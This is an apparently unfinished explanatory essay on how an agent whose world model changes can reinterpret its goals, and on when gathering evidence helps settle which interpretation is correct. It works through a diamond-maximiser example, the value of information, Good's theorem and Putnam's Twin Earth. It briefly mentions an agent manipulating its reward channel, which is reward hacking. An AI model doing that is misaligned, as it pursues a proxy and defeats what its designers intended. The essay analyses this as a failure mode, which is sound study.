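# Whether gathering evidence can settle which interpretation of an agent's values is correct

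## World models, goals and rival interpretations

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about the outcomes it prefers, such as a person, a firm or a robot. It chooses using a world model and a utility function. The world model, or ontology, is the set of objects and states the agent uses to describe and predict its surroundings. The utility function assigns a number to each of those states, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its world model with a better one, but its utility function still covers only the states of the old one. The agent then has to restate its goal in the new terms, and there may be several ways to do that. A natural reaction is to put off anything drastic and gather evidence about which restatement is right. Whether evidence could settle this depends on what kind of question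 it is.

An example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* illustrates the ordinary case, without a crisis. A conservationist who cares only about eradicating weeds and pests can release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or continue uprooting the plant by hand. The two states of the world that matter to her are that the moth would eat the pear and that it would not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that eradication has a utility of 10, a thriving pear 0, and a thriving pear plus the money wasted on moths −2. If p is the probability that the moth would eat the pear, releasing it has an expected utility of 10p − 2(1 − p), and continuing by hand has an expected utility of 0. She should therefore release the moth whenever p is above 1/6.

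Only p is uncertain in that calculation. The numbers 10, 0 and −2 are fixed before she starts, and Steele and Stefánsson say that they take an agent's basic ends as given. They study agents whose list of possibilities grows. A tenant deciding whether to buy a flat may realise that the landlord could sell up, which adds a possibility (they call this expansion). The same tenant may realise that interest rates could rise, which splits old possibilities into finer ones (refinement). Neither discovery does much to undermine the tenant's goal of making ends meet. Steele and Stefánsson mention, but set aside, more complicated cases in which the agent also deletes possibilities it used to entertain. An ontological crisis can be a severe case of this kind, because the agent may delete the things its goal was about.

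### A goal without a domain

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, stated the problem formally. Call the old world model O₀ and the new one O₁. The programmers understood O₀ and wrote a utility function for it by hand:

U₀: O₀ → ℝ

which means that U₀ takes a state of O₀ and returns a real number. The agent has since come to believe that O₁ is the more accurate model. To plan with O₁ it needs a function U₁: O₁ → ℝ, and nobody has given it one. U₀ won't do, because a function has no value outside its domain. Asking U₀ for the utility of a state of O₁ is like looking up the price of a haircut in a bookshop's catalogue.

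De Blanc describes an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its goal is about atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, atoms are no longer clear-cut objects, and the model may contain no reference to them at all.

One way to avoid the crisis is to state the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the numbers that arrive on its reward channel, and that channel stays defined however the agent's model of physics changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change things in the world. The reward is only a proxy for those changes, and an agent that pursues the proxy may manipulate the channel. Freezing the world model would also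 avoid the crisis, but an agent that can never improve its model is not very powerful. De Blanc's remedy is a translation map, a function (possibly probabilistic) from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀, which lets the agent look up the old utilities.

If the two models share no states, then every assignment of numbers to the states of O₁ is formally compatible with U₀. Most of these assignments are silly, but rejecting them requires a further premise about how the two models correspond or what the goal was for. A value interpretation is one candidate way of restating the old goal in the terms of the new model, and a problem arises when more than one sensible candidate remains.

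### The diamond maximiser

The running example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The goal is deliberately simple, so the designers don't have to explain a concept like justice or happiness to a machine. The designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and they teach the agent what they know. In its world model, each atom is a basic object with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds with. Carbon is type 6. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four type-6 objects.

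Then the agent finds the evidence for nuclear physics. Atoms turn out to have parts, and the best available model contains no basic objects of type 6.

Arbital describes a version of the agent that cannot adapt because it can only consider universes made of basic atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the results of quantum experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's camera. The agent therefore concludes that it is looking at a simulation and tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside. It keeps its original utility function exactly, but is useless to anyone who wanted diamonds.

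Common sense suggests instead that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons all along, together with its electrons, and that the agent should go on counting those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and its article treats finding a general rule for it as an open problem. Even if the agent manages this step, it faces a complication, because nuclei with six protons can have different numbers of neutrons. About 99% of the carbon on Earth is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and about 1% is carbon-13, with seven. A trace, roughly one atom in a trillion in atmospheric carbon, is carbon-14, with eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as the others, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

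Does carbon-14 count as carbon? Here are two value interpretations of the old goal.

- **The broad interpretation:** an atom counts as carbon if its nucleus has six protons. Carbon-14 counts.
- **The narrow interpretation:** an atom counts as carbon if its nucleus has six protons and is stable. Carbon-12 and carbon-13 count, and carbon-14 does not.

Both interpretations have a basis in the old model. The broad one goes by chemistry, which is what the old type numbers tracked. The narrow one keeps the old model's assumption that an atom of type 6 stays type 6. Atoms were basic in that model, so carbon couldn't turn into nitrogen.

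The two interpretations give almost exactly the same count for natural diamonds, so the designers could have shown the agent every diamond ever mined without distinguishing between the interpretations. The counts can differ for manufactured diamond. In December 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority's *Diamonds are forever?* announced the first battery made with carbon-14 diamond, which draws a tiny current from the radioactive decay. The University of Bristol's *Scientists and engineers produce world's first carbon-14 diamond battery* says that the battery has a thin film of carbon-14 diamond inside a casing of carbon-12 diamond. Both the film and the casing are diamond on the broad interpretation, but only the casing is on the narrow one.

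### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Is the film inside that casing diamond?" A person could ask this out of three quite different kinds of ignorance.

Someone who is undecided about nuclear physics is unsure which world model is true. This is called *model uncertainty*. Physicists have methods for reducing it, and those methods led the agent to this position.

A technician may accept nuclear physics and still not know whether this battery contains carbon-14 or the supplier shipped a dummy with ordinary carbon inside. This is *state uncertainty*, in which the model is fixed but the technician doesn't know which of its states the world is in. A mass spectrometer can count the carbon-14 atoms in a sample directly.

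An agent may accept nuclear physics, have read the isotope count, and know where every atom in the battery is, yet still be unsure whether the film counts toward its goal. This is *interpretation uncertainty*. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether people should care about it a great deal. Someone who knew all the facts about chimpanzee brains and abilities, including the smaller frontal cortex and the lack of recursive language, could still be unsure how much to care.

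The difference shows up in the formula for expected utility. Let m range over world models and s over the states of each model. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = Σₘ P(m) Σₛ P(s | m, a) · U(m, s)

P(m) represents uncertainty about the model, and P(s | m, a) represents uncertainty about the state. The formula has no term for uncertainty about interpretation, which concerns which function U should be. This is true of the standard theory in general. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the usual frameworks deal with uncertainty about facts and assume fixed values. The paper extends one of them so that values can also become more refined.

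De Blanc distinguishes model uncertainty from state uncertainty, then questions whether to keep the distinction. One could instead use a single large model that covers all the possibilities, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the others. This may well be tidier, but it does not reduce interpretation uncertainty. The broad and narrow interpretations are two ways of generalising from ordinary diamond to carbon-14 diamond, and nothing in the single model determines which one the agent should prefer.

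People confuse these uncertainties partly because a strange belief and a strange goal can produce the same behaviour. Arbital points out that an agent which gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks acts like one which believes in quarks but assigns the same utility to everything that could happen in such a universe. The stubborn agent that tried to make diamond outside the simulation fits either description. An observer who saw only its actions could not tell whether it had the physics wrong or had no interest in carbon made of smaller parts.

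### Ontological crises in people

People revise their world models too. The LessWrong entry *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the goals that depended on that faith. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about such crises in humans, doubts that this is a good example, because a world that contains gods, oneself, other people and inert matter is not so different from the same world without the gods. Moving from either one to a world of particles is a much larger change.

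Dai starts from a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a model whose basic objects include coins, furniture and pets. When a prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, the utility function receives no coins as input and the robot crashes. Dai then argues that people are built in a similar way. The everyday human model divides the world into oneself, other people and inert matter, and represents the amount of pain someone feels rather like a label attached to that person. Human concern responds to this label, which is missing from a list of particles with their positions and velocities.

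People who learn that apples consist of atoms still have no trouble eating them. Dai thinks this is because people mostly don't translate their goals into physics. They keep the everyday model, with their goals attached, and bring in physics for particular calculations, so they never have to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. Dai considers this arrangement clever but doubts that it would work in a future where people exist as many copies on unusual hardware, or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries. Dai also takes seriously the bleaker possibility that no translation of human goals into physics is principled enough to deserve acceptance, in which case there would be no right translation to discover.

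### Waiting before an irreversible act

Return to the diamond maximiser, and suppose that it has enough material for one very large project which it cannot undo. One process would yield 100 units of carbon-14 diamond. The other would yield 60 units of carbon-12 diamond. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Process | Utility on the broad interpretation | Utility on the narrow interpretation |
|---|---|---|
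| Carbon-14 process | 100 | 0 |
| Carbon-12 process | 60 | 60 |

The agent accepts nuclear physics and knows exactly what each process would produce, but it doesn't know which column to use. It could also do nothing for now, which seems sensible because a mistake would be permanent.

Gathering evidence could help the conservationist. She could test the moth on a few cactuses in a sealed greenhouse, and the result might move p across the 1/6 threshold and change what she ought to do. The diamond maximiser can also run experiments, such as measuring the half-life of carbon-14 more precisely or mapping the film atom by atom. But the broad and narrow interpretations share the same physics, so they come with the same predictions for all these measurements. No result would therefore give the agent a reason to switch from one interpretation to the other.

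Perhaps the agent should instead wait for its designers to tell it which interpretation is correct. Arbital raises the difficulty that the agent's concept of a designer also comes from its old world model, so it may look for beings made of basic carbon atoms and find only quantum fields. Even if it does find its designers, their answer helps only if what they meant, or what they say now, determines which interpretation is correct.

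So the usual case for patience is incomplete here. Waiting before an irreversible act helps an agent choose between interpretations only if the agent may learn something in the meantime that bears on which one is right.

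## When waiting for evidence has value

To judge whether waiting is worthwhile, an agent can estimate how much better it would choose with the evidence than without it. Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the formula for an agent who doesn't know the state of the world. If the agent knows the state but is unsure what its goal amounts to, value interpretations can take the place of states:

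VOI = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σᵢ P(i | e) Uᵢ(a) − maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) Uᵢ(a)

Here i ranges over the interpretations, a over the available plans and e over the possible results of an observation. Uᵢ(a) is the utility of plan a if interpretation i is correct. P(i) is the agent's probability for interpretation i before the observation, and P(i | e) is its probability after result e. In the first term, the maximum is inside the sum over results because the agent can pick a different plan for each result. In the second term, the agent has to pick one plan without knowing the result.

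Replacing states with interpretations assumes that "which interpretation is correct?" has an answer the agent can assign probabilities to. It also assumes that utilities under different interpretations can be measured on the same scale.

### A worked example

The diamond maximiser had a safe option, the carbon-12 process, which was worth 60 on either interpretation. Suppose instead that an agent has two plans and each is good on only one interpretation. The agent gives each interpretation a probability of 0.5, and it can carry out only one of the plans. (These numbers are invented, like the others in the examples below unless a source is named.)

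| Plan | Utility if the first interpretation is correct | Utility if the second is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 60 |

Without evidence, plan A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50 and plan B has 0.5 × 60 = 30, so the agent chooses plan A.

With perfect evidence, the agent would learn half the time that the first interpretation is correct, choose plan A and get 100. The rest of the time it would learn that the second is correct, choose plan B and get 60. Its average would be 80, compared with 50 without evidence, so perfect evidence is worth 30. No evidence about the interpretation can be worth more than that, so the agent should never give up more than 30 to get some.

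Most evidence is imperfect. A signal might point to the correct interpretation 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, whichever interpretation is correct. If it points to the first, the agent's probability for the first rises to 0.8, which makes plan A worth 80 and plan B 12. If it points to the second, the probability of the first drops to 0.2, which makes plan A worth 20 and plan B 48, so the agent switches to plan B. Both results are equally likely in advance, so the agent expects 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 48 = 64, and the signal is worth 14.

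A signal that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, even though it moves the agent's probability from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. When it points to the second interpretation, plan A is still worth 40 and plan B only 36, so the agent stays with plan A, as it would have without the signal. If the agent switched plans based on the signal, it would expect only 48, which is less than the 50 it expects from ignoring it.

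Following a signal with accuracy q has an expected utility of 0.5q × 100 + 0.5q × 60 = 80q, compared with 50 for ignoring it. Following it is better when q is above 50/80, or 62.5%. For any accuracy of at least 50%, the signal's value is therefore 80q − 50 or zero, whichever is larger.

| Accuracy of the signal | Plan A when it points to the second interpretation | Plan B in the same case | Value of the signal |
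|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 48 | 14 |
| 62.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| 60% | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 0 |

The threshold exists because the stakes are unequal. Liang considers a similar case where the right choice is worth 1 in either state and the wrong choice is worth 0. In that case, a signal with accuracy q is worth q − 1/2, so any signal better than a coin toss helps. Here plan A starts 20 ahead, so a weak signal can't change the choice.

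### Why a signal can be worth nothing

The 60% signal and the 50% signal both have a value of zero, but for different reasons. Bayes' rule gives the agent's probability for an interpretation after result e:

P(i | e) = P(e | i) · P(i) / P(e)

If result e is equally likely under every interpretation, then P(e | i) = P(e), so the two cancel in Bayes' rule and P(i | e) = P(i). If this is true of every possible result, looking doesn't change the agent's probabilities, and it chooses the same plan as before. Looking therefore has positive value only if some result is more likely under one interpretation than under another.

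This isn't enough, as the 60% signal shows. If a single plan remains best after every result, both terms of the formula equal that plan's expected utility, and their difference is zero. The value is positive if some result that could occur would make the agent prefer a different plan, because the agent gains when it switches and loses nothing otherwise.

An agent whose signal is too weak to change its choice may only need more of the same. Suppose that it gets two 60% signals, each with its own independent chance of error. Both point to the second interpretation with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if the first is correct, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the second is. When that happens, the probability of the first interpretation falls to 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31. Plan A is then worth about 31 and plan B about 42, so the agent switches. One signal was worth nothing, but the pair is worth 2.8, and a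 long enough run of them is worth nearly as much as perfect evidence. An agent that priced each signal separately would never start collecting them. (The reverse also happens. In an exercise of Liang's with equal stakes, one 75% signal is useful and a second adds nothing.)

Each result of a 50% signal is equally likely under both interpretations, so even a million results leave the agent's probability at 0.5. Higher stakes don't help either. If every utility in the example were a thousand times larger, the 80% signal would be worth 14,000 and the 50% signal would still be worth nothing. The diamond maximiser's measurements of carbon-14 are uninformative in the same way.

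The agent might still have a reason to run physics experiments, because it could learn about its plans from them. Suppose that if the first interpretation is correct, plan A would yield either 160 or 40, with equal chances, and a laboratory test would reveal which. The average is 100, as before. If the test shows 160, plan A is worth 80 and the agent keeps it. If the test shows 40, plan A is worth only 20 and the agent switches to plan B, which is worth 30. With the test, the agent expects 55 instead of 50, so the test is worth 5. The test leaves the agent exactly as unsure about its goal as it was before, so an agent can have good reason to wait for evidence even if that evidence won't tell it what its goal means.

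### Why free evidence does no harm to a standard agent

None of the values in the table can be negative, because an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a short proof of this in 1967, but the idea is older. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched a version in unpublished notes in the 1920s, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published the central result in 1931.

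The proof takes three steps. By Bayes' rule, P(e) · P(i | e) equals P(i) · P(e | i), so the expected utility of choosing after looking is

Σₑ maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) P(e | i) Uᵢ(a)

For each interpretation, the probabilities P(e | i) of the different results add up to 1. Splitting the expected utility of choosing without looking into one part for each result therefore gives

maxₐ Σₑ Σᵢ P(i) P(e | i) Uᵢ(a)

The two expressions differ only in whether the agent maximises before or after summing. Picking the largest number in each group and adding them gives at least as much as picking one plan and adding its numbers across all the groups.

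Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income after tax could impose one tax regime on all fifty US states, or choose the best regime for each state separately. Choosing separately gives a total at least as high, because the government can still choose the same regime everywhere. Likewise, an agent that looks at a signal can still carry out plan A whatever it sees.

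They also argue that the benefit comes from making the choice depend on the answer, and that knowing the answer is just one way to do this. A gambler could program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, without finding out the material. An agent unsure about its goal might likewise leave the choice of plan to someone who knows which interpretation is correct. This would work only if that person's choice depended on which one was correct.

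David Blackwell, an American mathematician and statistician, studied the related problem of when one experiment is better than another for everyone. His answer uses the idea of a garbling, which is what results when someone takes the outcome of an experiment and adds noise to it. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem, three conditions are equivalent:

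- The second experiment is a garbling of the first.
- Any way of matching actions to the true state that is possible with the second experiment is also possible with the first.
- Every agent that maximises expected utility likes the first at least as much as the second, whatever its starting probabilities and whatever it wants.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that a garbling of an experiment is never more useful than the original. He proved the converse only for problems with two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof of Sherman and Stein's result for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

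The 60% signal in the example is a garbling of the 80% signal. Reversing each reading of the 80% signal with probability 1/3 produces it, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. Good's result is the special case in which the second experiment is seeing nothing, because seeing nothing is a garbling of every experiment.

Noise can't turn a 50% signal into anything better. Reverse its readings as often as you like, or run them through any amount of statistical software, and the output still points to the correct interpretation half the time. So if an agent has measured everything about the carbon-14 film and the measurements are equally likely on both interpretations, a cleverer analysis of the same measurements will not make them bear on the choice between the interpretations. (Whether an agent could make progress by reflecting on the interpretations themselves is a separate matter.)

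Blackwell's theorem leaves many pairs of experiments unranked. With three interpretations, one experiment might separate the first from the other two, while another separates the second from the other two. Which experiment is more useful depends on which interpretations call for different plans, so an agent can't choose its research by asking which experiment is most informative in general.

### The value of keeping a choice open

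Good's theorem covers only free evidence. Ahmed and Salow stress that evidence is free only if gathering it takes no money or time and loses no opportunities, a condition that waiting usually doesn't meet.

Economists studying wilderness had to account for decisions that can't be undone. Planners can flood a valley for a reservoir this year or next, but they can't restore it afterwards. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry in separate work, showed that planners who ignore the chance of learning more about the valley's worth will undervalue leaving it alone for now. Arrow and Fisher called the value these planners overlook quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and lists its three ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

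Irreversibility matters because an agent that could undo plan A without loss would have no need to wait. It could start plan A today and switch to plan B if the evidence favored B.

Suppose that the agent in the example can carry out plan A now, which is worth 50, or wait a year and then choose between the plans. Waiting costs c, perhaps because materials decay or the result comes later. During the year it will see the 80% signal. Quasi-option value compares two ways of waiting, one in which the agent will use the signal and one in which it will choose without it:

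- Expected utility of waiting with the signal: Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σᵢ P(i | e) Uᵢ(a) − c = 64 − c
- Expected utility of waiting without the signal: maxₐ Σᵢ P(i) Uᵢ(a) − c = 50 − c

Subtracting the second from the first removes c and leaves the formula for the value of information. Quasi-option value, 14 here, is therefore the value of information given that the choice stays open. Whether the agent should keep the choice open also depends on the cost.

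| Cost of waiting | Plan A now | Wait without the signal | Wait with the signal | Quasi-option value | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 64 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 50 | 46 | 60 | 14 | 10 |
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 44 | 14 | −6 |

In the last row, waiting is a mistake even though its quasi-option value is still 14. According to *Quasi-option value* (1987), economists who had argued that quasi-option value could be negative had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which corresponds to the last column and can be positive or negative.

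Quasi-option value can also differ from the signal's value in the whole problem, where the agent is free to act at once. With a waiting cost of 4, an agent without access to the signal would carry out plan A immediately and get 50, while an agent with access would wait and expect 60. The signal is therefore worth 10, less than the quasi-option value of 14, because the agent wouldn't have waited without it. *Information and the concept of option value* shows more generally that, when the choice is between full development and none, the two quantities are distinct but one bounds the other.

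These calculations assume that the signal arrives whether or not the agent acts. Sometimes the agent must act to get the evidence, as in the conservationist's greenhouse trial of the moth.

With a 50% signal instead of an 80% signal, the quasi-option value is zero. The agent is still uncertain and plan A is still irreversible, but the agent cannot learn from the signal, so it loses c by waiting a year and gains nothing. The decision is harder when the agent does not know whether the signal is informative, but waiting can still help only if it is.

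### Where Good's result fails

Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, has one definite probability for each possibility, updates by Bayes' rule and is certain that it will keep doing all this after seeing the evidence. If any of these assumptions is false, free evidence can have a negative value.

**Aversion to risk.** The philosopher Lara Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that lets a rational agent care about how spread out the possible results are. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, gives a simple version. An option's value is its worst possible utility plus each successive improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improved utility. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer uses r(p) = p. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

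The diamond maximiser's choice between two processes shows how this can go wrong. The carbon-14 process is worth 100 or 0, depending on the interpretation, and the carbon-12 process is worth 60 on either. If each interpretation has a probability of 0.5, a cautious agent values the carbon-14 process at 0.25 × 100 = 25, so it chooses the carbon-12 process.

Now suppose the agent can get a free signal that is 80% accurate. If the signal points to the broad interpretation, the carbon-14 process is worth 0.64 × 100 = 64 to the agent, so it will take the gamble. If the signal points to the narrow one, it will choose the safe process. Before the signal arrives, this policy gives 0 with probability 0.1, 60 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.4. Its risk-weighted value is 0.81 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 55, which is less than the 60 the agent gets without the signal. The agent should therefore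 refuse the signal, although an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value it at 10.

Refusing the evidence makes sense here only if the agent can't commit to the safe process before looking. Some decision theorists think a rational agent could keep such a commitment, and others see the result as a reason to reject risk-weighted utility. The case matters for uncertainty about values when one option is tolerable on every interpretation, because a little evidence could then leave a cautious agent worse off. Perfect evidence doesn't carry this risk, and in this example it is worth 10 to the agent because it would raise the risk-weighted value from 60 to 70.

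**Imprecise probabilities.** An agent that can't settle on a single probability may work with a range instead. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such an agent may effectively accept a loss to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that it can do better by ignoring information, even if the information is relevant to what it wants to predict.

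An informant of unknown reliability is enough to produce the problem. Suppose the agent can choose plan A, plan B or a new plan C, which is worth 40 on either interpretation. The agent's probability for each interpretation is exactly 0.5, so it prefers plan A, which has an expected utility of 50. An informant then offers to name the correct interpretation, but the agent has no idea whether the informant is always right, always wrong or somewhere in between. Whichever interpretation the informant names, the agent's probability for it widens from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, an effect called dilation. An agent that judges each plan by its lowest expected utility across that range will then choose plan C. Judged by the agent's original probabilities, listening to the informant has lowered its expected utility from 50 to 40.

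This result depends on the agent's decision rule. Ahmed and Salow note that some theories for imprecise probabilities may preserve a weak form of Good's theorem. But the problem can still arise for value interpretations, because nobody has a record of how often narrow readings of old goals have turned out correct. Without such a record, a precise probability of 0.5 is hard to defend, and an agent that admits this may end up with a range of probabilities.

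**Not acting on what one learns.** Skyrms gives two examples of people who should not expect to gain by gathering evidence. One is a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The other is a compulsive loser who understands the evidence perfectly and then picks the worst option.

This failure seems the most serious of the three for an agent unsure about its values, because those values will also guide its later choices. Suppose the agent expects someone to rewrite its goal during the year, so that it will carry out plan B whatever the signal shows. Even if the signal is perfect, waiting is then worth 30 before any costs, while acting now is worth 50.

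Skyrms also gives a condition that separates learning from other changes of mind. If the agent supposes that it will later give a claim a probability of 0.8, it should give the claim 0.8 under that supposition, and the same holds for every other probability. Its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must therefore average to its present one. The 80% signal meets this condition because it leads to 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time, which averages to the present 0.5. An agent now at 0.5 that expects to be 90% sure of the second interpretation next year, whatever happens, does not meet it. That agent may be expecting persuasion, tampering or a fault in its own reasoning, and Good's theorem gives no reason to wait for any of those.

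Russell points out that the theorem covers only agents who are certain to remain expected-utility maximisers, so it also excludes those who might change after learning that a different theory of choice is correct.

Good's theorem has other exceptions that have less to do with values. Looking can change the thing observed, as when Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lights his only match to check that it is dry. Perception can also be systematically misleading. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with 60 positions, where a glance can only narrow the hand's location to three neighbouring positions. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so it supports the false claim that the number is even. When the number is even, a glance likewise supports the false claim that it is odd. Someone who will bet on odd or even based on a glance should therefore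 prefer not to look. This could matter for values if an agent's evidence about them came from something equally imprecise, such as introspection, but that is speculative.

### Comparing utilities across interpretations

The example also relied on a common scale for the two interpretations. Harris (2021) similarly argues in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* that when an agent is uncertain between decision theories, the value of finding out which is correct is well defined only if the agent can compare the stakes under each theory.

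Suppose the agent doubles every utility under the second interpretation, so that plan B is worth 120 instead of 60 when that interpretation is correct. An agent that was certain of the second interpretation would behave exactly as before, since doubling all its utilities doesn't change what it prefers. But an unsure agent now chooses plan B without evidence, for an expected utility of 60. If the 60% signal points to the first interpretation, plan A has an expected utility of 60 and plan B 48, so the agent switches to plan A. The signal, which was worthless before the doubling, now raises the agent's expected utility by 6, to 66.

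Whether a weak signal is worth waiting for can depend on a choice of units that no measurement of the world has fixed. The 50% signal has no value in any units, because it doesn't change the agent's probabilities.

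## What would make one interpretation correct

Suppose the diamond maximiser finds an old notebook in which one of its designers wrote "nothing radioactive". This should make the narrow interpretation, on which carbon-14 doesn't count, more probable if the designers' intentions decide what counts as diamond, but the notebook is irrelevant if the chemistry of carbon decides. The formula for the value of information uses the probability of each observation if a given interpretation were correct. Nobody can assign that probability to the notebook entry without first saying what would make an interpretation correct.

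A bridge principle is an assumption about which fact makes one interpretation of an agent's values correct. That fact could be what the designers intended, what the agent tends to do, the underlying structure of the samples the designers pointed at, what the agent or its designers would conclude after ideal reflection, or an evaluative truth that depends on none of these. There may also be no such fact.

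### Intentions and dispositions

If the designers' intentions determine which interpretation is correct, the agent should read their notes, interview them and find out what they wanted diamond for. Designers who wanted drill bits might accept any atoms that bond in the right way, while designers who wanted a monument to last a million years would not accept atoms that turn into nitrogen. But the designers had never heard of neutrons, so they can't have had a view about carbon-14 itself.

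Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, argues that people's intentions can settle cases they never thought about. Antoine Lavoisier, the French chemist who introduced the names "hydrogen" and "oxygen" in the 1780s, knew nothing about nuclei. But he used an element's name for something that survives chemical change and explains how the element's compounds behave. Nuclear charge, which is the number of protons, explains nearly all of that behavior, and atomic weight explains very little. Hendry concludes that Lavoisier's names already applied to atoms according to their nuclear charge, so every isotope of hydrogen was hydrogen from the start.

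Hydrogen is the awkward case because water made with its heavier isotope slows some metabolic processes by a factor of 6 or 7, which is enough to kill fish. Hendry calls this extreme because the effect shrinks quickly as atoms get heavier, and reactions with chlorine-37 are only about 1% slower than those with chlorine-35.

If the diamond maximiser's designers had intentions like Lavoisier's, carbon-14 counts as carbon. Chemistry experiments would then bear on the interpretation, because an agent that didn't know how carbon-14 reacts could find out whether carbon-14 behaves enough like ordinary carbon. The experiments are uninformative only if the agent already knows the chemistry or has no bridge principle connecting the chemistry to its goal.

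If the agent's own dispositions determine which interpretation is correct, we can test an interpretation more simply, by showing the agent, or a simulated copy of it, a lump of carbon-14 diamond and seeing whether its diamond count goes up. But an agent with a faulty sensor may also be disposed to count glass. If every disposition is authoritative, the agent can never make a mistake about diamond. Avoiding that result requires a way to tell which dispositions are sound, and a theorem on inferring preferences shows that behaviour alone doesn't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes.

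### The structure of the samples

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a different reason to doubt that dispositions are enough. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a compound he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and behaves like water at normal temperatures and pressures, and the inhabitants call it "water". He then considers two people in 1750, one on each planet, who are exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings. Nobody on either planet could yet tell the liquids apart. Putnam argues that the word "water" still applied to H₂O when the person on Earth used it and to XYZ when the duplicate did, so something outside their heads must account for the difference.

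His explanation starts with pointing. Someone who points at a glass and says "this is water" means the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as what is in the glass, provided that the glass contains what people usually call water and not, say, gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take an indefinite amount of scientific work. A person in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been wrong, though only later chemistry could have shown the mistake.

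On this account, waiting for evidence can make good sense. Imagine an official on Earth in 1750 who has to fill a reservoir with water, can't drain it afterwards, and has an offer of cheap XYZ. By Putnam's estimate chemists would need about fifty years to discover the difference. That is a long delay, but the official would be waiting for something that bears on the question. (Even then the answer might not be final. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, adds that later investigation could overturn even the most certain result.)

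Suppose the designers taught the agent its goal by pointing at natural diamonds. A mass spectrometer would find almost nothing in them but carbon's two stable isotopes. Carbon-14 diamond has the same number of protons in each nucleus but isn't stable, so whether it counts as the same material depends on which of these properties matters. The samples share both properties, so a more precise spectrometer won't reveal which one matters. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Schloeder explains in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* that any sample belongs to many kinds at once, so pointing at it doesn't single out one of them.

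Putnam answered that two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties. In *Externalism without Essentialism*, McDowell notes that Putnam took importance to depend on people's interests, and argues that this leaves several kinds of sameness instead of one. For example, ice and liquid water are the same substance in elementary chemistry but different substances in the theory of fluid flow. Similarly, a chemist can usually ignore the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14, but it mattered to the engineers who built the diamond battery, which depends on carbon-14 being radioactive.

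The philosopher Haukioja sets out an argument, due to Salmon, that shows where the extra assumption enters. The first premise, from the theory of reference, is that water is whatever is the same substance as this sample. The second, from the laboratory, is that this sample is H₂O. The conclusion that all water must be H₂O also requires a third premise, which comes from neither the theory nor the laboratory, that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. For diamond, putting "having the same number of protons" in the third premise would give the broad interpretation, and putting "having a stable nucleus with the same number of protons" there would give the narrow one.

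### Reflection, independent truth and nothing

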